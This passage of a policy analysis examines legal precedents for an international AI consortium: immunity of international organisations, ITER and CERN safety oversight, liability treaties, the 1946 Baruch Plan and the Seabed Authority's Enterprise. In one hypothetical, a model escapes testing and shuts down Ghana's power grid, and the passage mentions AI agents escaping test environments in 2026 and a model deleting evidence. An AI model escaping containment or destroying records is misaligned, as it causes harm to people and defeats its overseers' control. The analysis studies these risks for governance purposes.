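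The men had worked for a long time at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, under contracts with outside firms. They argued that a German law on temporary workers had made them employees of the agency. German labour courts at three levels considered only whether the agency was immune, and ruled that it was. The European court held that countries do not escape their human rights duties by giving a task to an international organisation and making it immune. A material factor was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The court found that they did, because they could have gone to the agency's independent appeals board or sued the firms that had hired them out. It therefore ruled that Germany had not violated their right to a court.

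A consortium with a laboratory in Europe would therefore be safer from lawsuits if it gave its staff an independent tribunal. But the European Court of Human Rights has treated the availability of another place to bring a claim as one factor in deciding whether to accept immunity, not as a requirement. In 2013 it accepted the UN's immunity from a Dutch lawsuit by relatives of people killed in the Srebrenica massacre, although they had nowhere else to sue the UN. The court also has no authority over Singapore or the United States.

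Immunity is harshest on outsiders who never chose to deal with the organisation. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. The UN had promised by treaty to provide a way to settle private claims, but it refused to consider the victims' claims. An American appeals court dismissed their lawsuit in 2016 because the UN was immune. This case is a closer parallel to an AI accident than an employment dispute is, because one careless act by an international body harmed a whole population.

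### The limits in American law

American courts now give many international organisations less protection from lawsuits than they used to. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to businesses, helped pay for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. The loan required the plant's operator to meet environmental standards. Local people sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters, alleging that it had carelessly kept paying while the plant broke those standards and damaged their health and livelihoods.

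The lower courts dismissed the case because they regarded the IFC's immunity as virtually absolute. In 2019 the Supreme Court disagreed, reversing decades of precedent (Perkins and Pei 2019, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*). It held that the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have. Foreign governments are not immune from claims based on their commercial activity in the United States.

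The villagers still lost. In *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the D.C. Circuit held that the core of their complaint was how the plant operated in India, and that the decisions made in Washington would not have been wrongful without that operation. The judges relied on an earlier case in which a woman bought a European rail pass in the United States but was injured in Austria, and the sale itself had not harmed her.

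A consortium could therefore make its decisions in Washington, cause harm abroad and remain immune in American courts. Its founders could also give it stronger protection than the 1945 law does, because the Supreme Court pointed out that an organisation's founding treaty can specify a different level of immunity. The UN still has close to absolute immunity by treaty.

### Whether members owe the organisation's debts

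Suing the member governments is no easier. The International Tin Council, a treaty organisation based in London, bought tin to keep the price up. When it ran out of money in October 1985, it owed banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds, and these creditors sued the member governments.

The governments were not liable for the Tin Council's debts because the council was a separate legal person and had made the tin contracts itself. The Court of Appeal concluded in 1988 that immunity would not have protected the governments if they had been liable, because the contracts were commercial, according to CAHDI's *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v. Department of Trade and Industry*, an entry in a Council of Europe database. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dismissed the creditors' appeals in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd. v. Australia* (1989). Even if international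 law had made the members liable, a British court could not have enforced the debt, according to a case summary, *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v International Tin Council*. The governments later settled with the creditors for part of the amount claimed.

The legal personality that lets a consortium own its chips would also tend to protect its members from its debts. The ITER Agreement, for example, explicitly provides that membership does not make a country liable for anything ITER does. This protection might make governments more willing to fund very dangerous research, but it would also give them less reason to insist on caution.

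### ITER and French nuclear law

ITER has immunity but must still obey its host's safety law. Article 14 of its treaty requires it to observe French rules on nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, health, the environment and protection from malicious acts. Under Article 12, immunity does not reduce this duty. French officials normally cannot enter the site without consent, but ITER and France have agreed a protocol for labour inspections.

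The French nuclear regulator, ASN, has used its power to hold up ITER's assembly. In 2013 it set a "hold point", a stage that ITER could not pass without ASN's approval, before workers welded together the first two sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel. Engineers considered this step irreversible, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*. In January 2022 ASN declined to release the hold point on schedule because it wanted more evidence about the strength of the building, limits on radiation exposure, and vessel sections that did not match their specified dimensions. In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, Perrier (2022), the project's head of safety, described such stops as a customary part of nuclear licensing.

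French regulators have also adapted rules that did not fit ITER. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) reports that ASN's successor agreed in April 2026 to exempt the vacuum vessel from pressure-equipment rules. The vessel's earlier classification came from fission reactors, where pressure is the main load on equipment.

Hold points would suit an AI laboratory. A regulator could require one before a very large training run, before a new model helps to design its successor, or before anyone connects a model to an outside network. These steps are hard to undo, and an outsider can tell whether the laboratory has taken them. But Article 14 works because France already had detailed nuclear law and a regulator with long experience of reactors. Copying it into MAGIC's treaty would achieve little in Singapore unless the government first wrote comparable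 rules for frontier AI. Singapore would also have to compete with MAGIC to hire the experts needed to apply those rules.

### CERN's certified rules

CERN's site crosses the border between France and Switzerland, and for decades its radiation safety came under both countries' rules. A draft agreement that CERN (2010) put to its council replaces this arrangement and lets the laboratory write its own rules. French and Swiss authorities then certify that CERN's rules protect people as well as their national law would, taking the laboratory's operating needs into account. The three parties meet at least twice a year. The authorities visit the site on agreed dates, and more often if necessary, and CERN has to report significant events immediately.

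The tripartite agreement gave France and Switzerland their first common legal basis for supervising CERN, according to ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010). Their everyday powers over CERN are weaker than France's over ITER because CERN must respond to their requests, but the agreement does not provide for hold points. But each country keeps its older right to protect its own security, which may include asking CERN to suspend operations. A single arbitrator decides disputes that the parties cannot settle.

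CERN's arrangement also depends on national law, because the authorities compare the laboratory's rules with their own. Countries hosting an AI consortium would therefore need rules for frontier AI before they could certify anything. The arrangement would spare a consortium with data centres in several countries from following a different rulebook in each. Half the computing power in Forethought's project would be outside the United States, possibly in several founding countries. But a developer that writes its own rules may leave out dangers that only its staff know about, and inspectors who arrive on an agreed date are unlikely to find a secret training run. A consortium could draft its rules as CERN does and submit to hold points as ITER does.

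A host with the power to stop the laboratory could also abuse that power, and immunity is meant to prevent such interference. The United States or China might press Singapore to find a safety problem. In Forethought's project, the American regulator might be too lenient because it would answer to the government that held most of the votes. An independent panel could review a stop order within days, as long as the order stayed in force during the review.

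### Who would try MAGIC's scientists

MAGIC's staff could go to prison for breaking their non-disclosure agreements, but MAGIC would have no criminal court, so some country would have to make leaking MAGIC's secrets a crime. If the accused scientist had immunity for official work, MAGIC would also have to waive it. If the scientist had already gone home, a prosecuting country such as Singapore would have to request extradition, and many countries do not extradite their own citizens.

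Under the treaty that created Euratom, each member must treat a leak of Euratom's secrets as a breach of its own secrecy laws, and must prosecute suspects within its jurisdiction if the European Commission or another affected member asks. MAGIC's members could accept the same duty. They would also need a law to support MAGIC's ban on similar work by former employees, because some courts, including California's, refuse to enforce most noncompete agreements.

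Immunity normally belongs to the organisation, not the employee. MAGIC's leaders could therefore waive it for a scientist who revealed a dangerous experiment and keep it for a director who had concealed one. ITER's treaty requires a waiver when immunity would impede justice, but only if the organisation's council decides that the waiver would not harm the interests of ITER and its members. That decision must be unanimous, so one government can block the waiver.

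An independent tribunal should decide instead. A report to the inspectorate should not count as a leak. For dismissals and lesser penalties, MAGIC could use the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which already hears complaints from CERN and ITER staff. Its judges would need security clearance to see the evidence in many of these cases.

### Forethought's contractors

The companies that developed AGI for Forethought's project would remain under national law. Regulators could inspect them, their employees could use ordinary labour courts, and injured people could sue them. This is an advantage over MAGIC. The European Court of Human Rights gave some weight to a similar possibility when it noted that the men in Darmstadt could sue the outside firms.

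A lawsuit against a contractor might still fail. The project would own the models, and if its records were immune from court orders, victims might not be able to prove what had gone wrong. The contractor could also argue that it had followed the project's instructions. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from some claims over equipment built to the government's precise specifications. It is unclear whether that defense would extend to contractors for a project in which the United States held 52% of the votes. A contractor would probably demand that the project cover any damages, and American law already gives many nuclear contractors similar protection.

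The original Intelsat had no legal personality until 1973. From 1964 its members jointly owned the satellites, and Comsat, an American company, managed the system for them. If MacAskill's project began the same way, its members would lack the protection that the Tin Council's separate personality gave its member governments. The allies would probably want that settled before the first large training run, especially since the United States could outvote them on most decisions.

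### A claim from a country outside the consortium

Suppose MAGIC is testing a model in Singapore and the model escapes, as companies' AI agents did from their test environments in 2026. It breaks into the computers that run Ghana's electricity grid and cuts off the power for a week. Hospital patients die, and the losses come to $2 billion. Ghana has not joined MAGIC, which has $500 million in insurance and reserves.

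If MAGIC had full immunity, a court in Singapore would dismiss the families' claims without asking whether MAGIC had been careless. Ghana's own courts might hear them, since Ghana never agreed to the immunity. But MAGIC's money and chips would be in member countries, whose courts would refuse to seize them. The Tin Council decision would make it harder to sue the members. Ghana's government could complain that Singapore had failed to prevent serious harm from its territory, but the International Court of Justice could hear that case only if both countries had accepted its jurisdiction. It could not hear a case against MAGIC, because only states can be parties. Ghana would probably have to negotiate for a voluntary payment.

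The families might do better if the laboratory were in the United States and had only the immunity that foreign governments have. Their case would be stronger than that of the Indian villagers because the careless containment would have happened on American soil, though MAGIC could compare its role to the IFC's if Ghana's grid company had been running the model itself. The families would also have to show that the test was a commercial activity. American courts look at the kind of act, not its purpose, and companies routinely test models. But the monopoly might help protect MAGIC from the suit, because no company could lawfully test a model like this one and MAGIC could therefore argue that the work was governmental.

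If MAGIC waived its immunity, the case could go ahead in Singapore, but the families would have to prove negligence. Courts usually judge negligence by comparing the defendant with other competent people doing the same work, and nobody else would be doing MAGIC's work. Much of the evidence would be secret. A waiver often allows a trial but not the seizure of the organisation's property, so the families might need a second waiver to collect. Even if they won the full $2 billion, MAGIC could pay only a quarter of it. Under a rule like ITER's, the members would then consult about the other $1.5 billion, and any one of them could block the larger budget needed to pay it.

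A special liability treaty could avoid most of these problems. The best model is probably the Space Liability Convention of 1972, under which a country that launches an object pays for damage on the ground whether or not it was careless. An international organisation can accept the same duty. The injured country claims from the organisation first. If the organisation has not paid the sum due within six months, the country can claim the whole amount from any of the organisation's members that have joined the convention. Canada invoked the convention after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over its territory in 1978. It claimed about C$6 million and received C$3 million.

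Under an AI version open to non-members, Ghana would have to prove only that MAGIC's model had caused the damage. MAGIC would pay $500 million and its members the remaining $1.5 billion. A country that provided 10% of MAGIC's budget would eventually owe $150 million, but Ghana could demand the full $1.5 billion from that country and leave it to recover the rest from the other members.

| | Full immunity | Waiver | Special liability treaty |
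|---|---|---|---|
| Where the claim goes | Negotiation between governments | A court in Singapore | MAGIC first, then a claims commission |
| What the claimants must prove | Nothing, since payment is voluntary | Negligence and causation | Causation |
| Money they can count on | None | Up to $500 million | $2 billion, if the members pay |
| Main weakness | MAGIC can refuse | Secret evidence and limited funds | Governments may not agree to it |

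Proving causation could still be hard if the model had deleted the evidence. Compensation would also be useless after human extinction, the danger MAGIC mainly exists to prevent, because nobody would be left to claim it. Liability could make members more careful about smaller accidents, but only the power to stop the laboratory in advance would help with the largest ones.

### Clauses for a founding treaty

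The treaty would need at least these provisions:

- The consortium is a legal person with a stated list of powers. It has no implied power to regulate other developers or to exceed any ceiling on its own training runs.
- Its model weights, premises and official work are immune from national courts, but claims for death, injury and damage to property are not.
- It writes safety rules that the host and an independent inspectorate must certify. Either can stop work at a hold point, and the stop remains in force during an appeal.
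- An independent tribunal decides whether to waive immunity, for the organisation and for its staff.
- The consortium pays for damage its models cause, without proof of fault. It carries insurance, and its members owe whatever it cannot pay. Non-members can claim too.
- An outside body keeps tamper-proof records of training and testing, which judges with security clearance can examine in private.
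- Every member makes leaking the consortium's secrets a crime and protects staff who report dangers to the inspectorate.
- Contractors remain subject to national safety and labour law. If the consortium agrees to pay their damages, victims can still sue.
- Disputes with the host or between members go to binding arbitration. ITER's treaty provides for arbitration only if the parties agree to it.

Governments would probably resist the liability clause most. ITER's members refused to be liable even for a fusion reactor, which could do far less damage than the systems a consortium would build. Negotiators could offer to cap each member's share, as some nuclear liability treaties cap what operators owe, but a low cap would leave victims to bear much of the cost of a large accident.

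## The 1946 plan for an international atomic monopoly

The founders of an AI consortium would ask powerful states to give up a technology they already have or could soon develop. The United States made a similar request in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It offered to put its own bomb plants under an international authority if every other country accepted that authority's monopoly on dangerous atomic work. Ten of the twelve members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union abstained, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

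### Why the first planners gave up on inspection

Five consultants to the State Department wrote the original version of the plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). One of them, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The group at first expected to design a system of inspection. The report became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, the official who supervised it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group.

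Under an inspection system, each country would run its own mines and reactors and promise not to make bombs. But the same plants can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, so inspectors would have to determine how a country intended to use the product. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a "dreary" job. They also thought that inspectors who did no research would fall behind and be unable to search intelligently for factories that used principles unknown to them.

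The 1946 plan would have given an international body the exclusive right to mine uranium. Anyone else who opened a mine would have been breaking the law, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would still have had to find the mine, but they would not have had to prove what the uranium was for.

### Dangerous and safe work

The consultants called the new body the Atomic Development Authority. They classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or concentrated uranium-235, and building the weapon.

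| Activity | Who could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | Authority only | Nobody could make a bomb without uranium |
| Enriching uranium, or making plutonium | Authority only | The product could go into a bomb |
| Research on atomic explosives | Authority only | It had to learn of new dangers first |
| Power reactors using "denatured" fuel | Countries and companies, with a licence and frequent visits | Turning the fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years |
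| Small research reactors | Countries and companies, with a licence | They held too little material |
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Anyone | They were no use in weapons |

The Authority would own all fissile material and lease some of it out. The reactors that made this material would also produce power, so the consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority and half from others.

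Part of this division rested on a technical mistake about denatured fuel, which contained an added substance that was supposed to make it useless in a bomb. The public had so many questions about denaturing that General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, convened a group of its scientists to assess it, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release from that April. Diluting uranium-235 with ordinary uranium makes it unusable in bombs until someone enriches it again, but no similar method works reliably for plutonium. The consultants expected some errors of this kind and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining the division.

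The plan called for spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among several countries, rather than relying on the Authority to defend them against their host governments. If one government seized those on its territory, the others could seize theirs, leaving the first with only a small lead.

### What Bernard Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN, largely because Congress and conservatives approved of him. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode might teach governments about AI, reports that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He kept the Authority and its exclusive right to do research on atomic explosives but left more of the mining to private industry.

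Baruch's main addition was punishment. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The UN Charter let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto sanctions, and Baruch wanted them to give up that right in atomic cases.

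Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this demand was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it even if it cast a veto, and if they were unwilling to fight, a vote would not help them. This seems right for the worst violations, the ones Baruch worried about most. The demand also gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to object.

Baruch was also more definite about when the United States would disarm. The consultants had left the date to negotiators. Under Baruch's plan, the control system had to be working and the penalties in place before the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining know-how. Zaidi and Dafoe also count an early survey of Soviet uranium among Baruch's changes, but the consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job. Both versions would have required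 the Soviet Union to reveal its resources while the United States still had its bombs and could abandon the plan.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a different treaty five days later. It reversed Baruch's order, with countries banning atomic weapons first and destroying all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Two UN committees would organise the exchange of scientific information and monitor compliance, but no international body would own mines or plants.

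*Pravda* asked why the United States should keep making bombs through most of the transition. The Soviet government also expected the United States and its allies to control the Authority, since they had a majority in the UN. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, thought any such organisation would "in reality" probably be American. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that, at the end of July, Gromyko told a private meeting that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated.

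The Soviet position on inspection later softened, at least on paper. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, describes cables from Stalin's files. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested offering permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. But these bodies would have come under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

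In *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946), Gromyko sent Moscow the text that Baruch wanted the Commission to adopt. It included a ban on atomic weapons and the disposal of existing bombs, but set no date for either. On 30 December the Commission approved its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although debate continued into 1948.

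### Why it failed

Some historians attribute the 1946 plan's failure mainly to Stalin. He had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, months before the Americans had a plan to offer, and he strongly opposed foreign inspectors. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Others emphasise the American terms. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. The historian Shane Maddock regards the plan as propaganda. Many American officials also saw little urgency, because they thought a lack of industry and good uranium ore would keep the Soviet Union from building a bomb for many years.

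Inspections posed another problem, which neither government had created. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown it where to bomb the Soviet programme, and some American generals were arguing for such an attack. Less thorough inspections could have missed a secret plant. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes was enough to make the plan fail, and that better policymaking alone would probably not have saved it.

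That conclusion is reasonable, but there is better evidence that these terms failed than that any terms would have. Gromyko's remark is a recollection, and historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The United States also never offered to stop making bombs during the talks, so nobody knows how Stalin would have responded, though he might well have refused. The order of concessions still mattered a great deal, and a consortium could face the same problem. If China had to open its data centres to inspectors while American companies continued training larger models, it could make the same complaint as *Pravda*.

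### AI proposals that invoke the plan

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* names the Baruch Plan as the most appropriate model for its proposal, ahead of CERN and ITER. The laboratory would belong to a consortium of countries and AI companies, cost at least $15 billion to start, and try to build the most capable safe AI. A new intergovernmental organisation would ban unsafe AI. The companies would receive a share of the revenue and could keep developing AI within safety limits. The proposal is therefore less exclusive than the 1946 plan, under which only the Authority could do the dangerous work.

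The proposal wrongly describes the Baruch Plan as "nearly achieving its ambitious goals". The ten votes in favour mattered little without the support of the Soviet Union, the country most likely to build the next bomb.

The same campaigners, led by Rufo Guerreschi, announced the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in 2024. The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* describes a plan to gather campaign groups first and then countries, which would found a global federal organisation for AI. In *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, a funding appeal that raised no money, Guerreschi promises to avoid the failures of 1946 by negotiating the treaty more inclusively.

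The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which has ten member organisations, has since narrowed its strategy. It reported in 2026 that it was turning to private consultations on a treaty led by the United States and China, and claimed to have working channels to four of the twelve "power brokers" it wanted to reach. Guerreschi lists Vice President JD Vance, Sam Altman and Elon Musk among the people who might persuade President Trump. The new strategy probably reflects the lesson of 1946 better than the original did, because a wide coalition of countries could not make up for the lack of a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union. There is no sign yet that either the American or the Chinese government has adopted the idea.

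### How well the comparison fits AI

The consultants' plan depended on atomic energy requiring uranium. They wrote that control would be vastly more difficult if people could soon get atomic energy from clay or iron, and they wanted a system that would work for the next decade or two. The nearest equivalent to uranium in AI is the advanced chip, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes tracking. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs, whereas a bomb always needs several kilograms of fissile material. Chip controls are therefore unlikely to work for as long as the consultants expected uranium controls to.

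Illegal AI work would also be harder to recognise. A large data centre is about as easy to find as a uranium enrichment plant, but it has many lawful uses, so finding one would not prove a violation. MAGIC's fixed compute threshold follows the consultants' principle fairly closely, since a training run above it would be illegal whatever its purpose. Forethought's narrower ban, which depends on what a model is for, would raise the questions about motive that the consultants wanted to avoid. To get a signal as clear as an illegal mine, a consortium would have to own every large cluster of AI chips and rent out computing power for permitted work, which neither MAGIC nor Forethought's project would do. In 1946 uranium had few commercial uses, so an international body could have taken control of it without disrupting much business.

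The consultants' protection against seizure would also be weaker for an AI consortium. A government that seized a plutonium plant would have needed months to make a bomb, giving other countries time to respond, whereas one that seized a data centre with a finished model inside could start using it the same day. The consortium could give every host country a copy of the model in advance, but this would make the model somewhat less secure.

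In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, although it shared some of the knowledge and raw materials with Britain and Canada. A treaty on frontier AI would be harder to agree in one respect, because it would have to stop many more organisations, in at least two countries, from developing the technology themselves. But the rivals are now more equal, which perhaps makes agreement easier. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the superpowers might have found a fair bargain more easily if they had been equally strong. Chinese AI companies are much closer to the American leaders than the Soviet Union was to the United States in 1946, so the two countries could at least make similar concessions at the same time.

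The clearest difference between the 1946 plan and an AI consortium is private ownership. The American government owned its bomb plants, so it could offer them to the Authority without buying anyone out. The consultants asked how to compensate the owners of uranium deposits but left the answer to later negotiators. Baruch made concessions to private mining even though the atomic industry was still small. For AI, the question of compensation would extend to the leading developers, whose shareholders could lobby against the treaty.

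## The International Seabed Authority's Enterprise as a precedent

The Baruch Plan failed, but governments later agreed to create an international operator for a valuable resource. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea set up the International Seabed Authority to control mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. It also gave the Authority its own mining operator, the Enterprise, to extract, process and sell minerals on behalf of all countries. As of 2026, the Enterprise has two staff and has never mined anything.

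The seabed minerals that interest companies most are polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese and lie several kilometres down. Many are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In 1970, after a campaign by Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, the UN General Assembly declared the deep seabed "the common heritage of mankind" but did not settle who would mine it.

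### From an exclusive operator to a parallel system

Many developing countries wanted the Authority to control all the mining and do it directly, with companies taking part only as its contractors or partners. They feared that the few countries with the necessary technology would otherwise take the best sites before anyone else could compete. The developing countries negotiated as the Group of 77 and had a large majority at the treaty conference, which began in 1973. The industrial countries wanted an Authority that would do little more than issue licences.

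In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, backed a compromise later known as the parallel system. Companies and governments would mine some sites under contract with the Authority, and the Enterprise would mine others. To make this acceptable, Kissinger offered to help finance the Enterprise's first mine and to include technology transfer in the treaty. Nigeria's delegation suggested instead that every mine be a joint venture with the Enterprise, but the conference kept the parallel system.

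The Group of 77 had the votes to demand an exclusive operator, but it gave up on one because it lacked the ships, mining machines and money that a monopoly would have needed to mine anything.

### How an applicant divides a site

Under the Convention, a company that wants a mining contract must propose an area large enough for two mines. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gives the Authority all its survey data. The Authority then has 45 days to choose which part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company can get a contract for the other.

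Parents use the same method when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Suppose the nodules in an area are worth $4 billion after costs. If the company divides the area into parts worth $3 billion and $1 billion, the Authority will take the $3 billion part. Because the company keeps the less valuable part, it does best by making the two parts equal in value.

The method depends on the company reporting its data honestly. A company that knew of a rich deposit in the part that looked poorer could conceal it and hope that the Authority chose the other part. But if the company hands over everything it knows, the Authority does not have to set a price for the seabed and gets a surveyed site without paying for the survey.

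Some minerals, including the metal sulphides that form around hot vents, are harder to divide this way. For these, the Authority's later rules let an applicant offer a stake in a future joint venture instead of a second site. The Enterprise would receive at least 20%, half of it free.

### The duties that industrial countries refused

The Convention required its members to finance the Enterprise's first mine by lending half the money without interest, in proportion to their contributions to the UN budget, and guaranteeing the Enterprise's borrowing for the rest. The United States then paid 25% of the UN budget, so if the mine and its processing plant had cost $1 billion, it would have lent $125 million to a competitor of American companies and guaranteed another $125 million of that competitor's borrowing.

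Mining companies also had to make their technology available to the Enterprise, on "fair and reasonable" commercial terms, if it could not buy an equivalent on the open market. They had to get assurances from their suppliers that the suppliers would do the same. The duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. Developing countries that wanted to mine a reserved site could claim the same right to the technology.

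Ronald Reagan's administration rejected these terms, although Kissinger had offered something similar six years earlier. The administration also objected to limits on seabed metal production, to the lack of a guaranteed American seat on the Authority's Council, and to a future review conference that could impose rule changes on countries that had not agreed to them. In April 1982 the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, while Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained.

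American companies already had another route under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license them to explore and mine in international waters. Congress intended the law to be temporary, until the United States joined a treaty, and claimed no sovereignty over the seabed. West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union soon passed laws of their own. In 1984 eight Western countries, including the United States, agreed not to license sites that overlapped one another's.

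The industrial countries could thus reject the Convention and still mine the seabed. Their companies would have mined under a disputed legal title, which might have deterred banks from financing them, but the threat to mine outside the Convention was credible enough to improve the countries' bargaining position.

### What the 1994 Agreement changed

By late 1993 sixty countries had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Nearly all were developing countries, so the Authority would have had few members able to fund it or mine the seabed. The UN Secretary-General had been holding talks since 1990 to persuade the other countries to join. These talks produced the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). Despite its title, the Agreement overrides the Convention wherever the two conflict.

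Section 2 revises the rules on the Enterprise. Paragraph 1 assigns the Enterprise's work to the Authority's secretariat, under an interim director-general chosen from the staff. That work consists of studies and assessments, such as tracking metal prices and evaluating data on reserved areas.

Paragraph 2 requires the Enterprise to conduct its first mining operations through joint ventures. The Council must consider making the Enterprise independent when someone applies for a joint venture with it or when the Council approves another operator's plan to mine. The Council must grant independence if joint ventures with the Enterprise accord with "sound commercial principles", a phrase the Agreement does not define.

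Paragraph 3 cancels the members' duty to finance the first mine and does not require them to finance any other. Paragraph 4 requires the Enterprise to sign a contract with the Authority and accept the same obligations as other miners. MAGIC's founders could usefully copy paragraph 4, exempting their laboratory only from the limit on training runs. Without such a provision, the laboratory might follow weaker safety rules than the companies below the limit.

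Under paragraph 5, the company that surveyed a reserved site gets the first chance to become the Enterprise's partner there. If the Enterprise does not apply to work the site within 15 years, the company may apply, provided it offers in good faith to include the Enterprise. The 15 years start when the site is reserved or when the Enterprise becomes independent, whichever is later, so they have not begun because the Enterprise is not yet independent.

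Section 5 ends the compulsory sale of technology. The Enterprise has to buy the technology it needs on the open market or get it through a joint venture. If it cannot, the Authority may ask mining companies and their governments to help, at commercial prices and with protection for intellectual property. Governments promise to cooperate, but no company has to sell. Section 6 removes the production limits.

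Section 3 lets small groups of countries block decisions by the Council, which has 36 members. If the members cannot reach consensus, most decisions on important matters need two thirds of the votes, and a majority within any one of four groups can stop them. Three of these groups have only four members each: major consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining, and major exporters from mines on land. Three investor countries can therefore defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support.

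Rejecting a mining plan that the Authority's expert commission has recommended is harder still. It takes two thirds of the Council and a majority in every group, so two of the four investors could block a rejection. The plan would also go ahead if the Council did not decide within the time limit, normally 60 days.

These concessions brought in Germany, Japan, France, Britain and Russia, but not the United States, whose objections had shaped many of them. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Agreement in 1994, but ratification requires the support of two thirds of the Senate, and the full Senate has never voted on it. The Agreement entitles the United States to a consumer seat on the Council if it joins. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), members elected Italy to one of these seats in July on the understanding that it would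 give up the seat to the United States.

### The Enterprise in 2026

The Enterprise is still part of the secretariat. Its interim director-general, Eden Charles, has one research assistant, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026). In July the Authority's members approved $794,500 for the Enterprise over 2027 and 2028, less than 3% of what they gave the secretariat. Some members had requested a roadmap of the Enterprise's activities, but Charles told them that even producing one would take more money.

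As of 2026, neither event that could start the Enterprise's move to independence has happened. No company has applied to the Authority for a contract to mine, as opposed to explore, so the Council has had no mining plan to approve. Charles has been looking for a joint-venture partner. He presented a draft agreement to mining companies in India in September 2025, then met a private company in Florida that November and is still negotiating with it. In 2013 the Council considered an earlier proposal, from the Canadian company Nautilus Minerals, and decided it was too soon for the Enterprise to become independent.

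In a joint venture, the partner would bring the money and technology, and the Enterprise would mainly contribute reserved sites. Some possible partners have hesitated because the Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining. In July, the Council again failed to finish them. By then, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or pause on seabed mining. Either could leave the Enterprise with nothing to operate for years.

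Private companies are already using some of the reserved sites, because developing countries can sponsor companies to explore them. Nauru sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga sponsored Tonga Offshore Mining, both of which are now subsidiaries of a Canadian business, The Metals Company. In September 2025 Charles did not object when a company sponsored by Bahrain applied for another reserved area. Small countries may earn fees and royalties this way, but the arrangement is very different from an international operator mining on behalf of all countries.

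### American licences outside the Authority

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under the 1980 Act. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order to speed up such permits, partly to reduce American dependence on rival countries for minerals. Congress had written the Act as a stopgap, and companies had hardly used it for decades, but it became a working alternative to the Authority.

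In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, American licences and applications cover about half as much seabed as the international community has designated for mining, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026), an analysis by the news organisation Mongabay. Most of the applications arrived within a year and a half, whereas the Authority has been issuing exploration contracts for 25 years. Some American claims overlap with the Authority's contracts and with each other.

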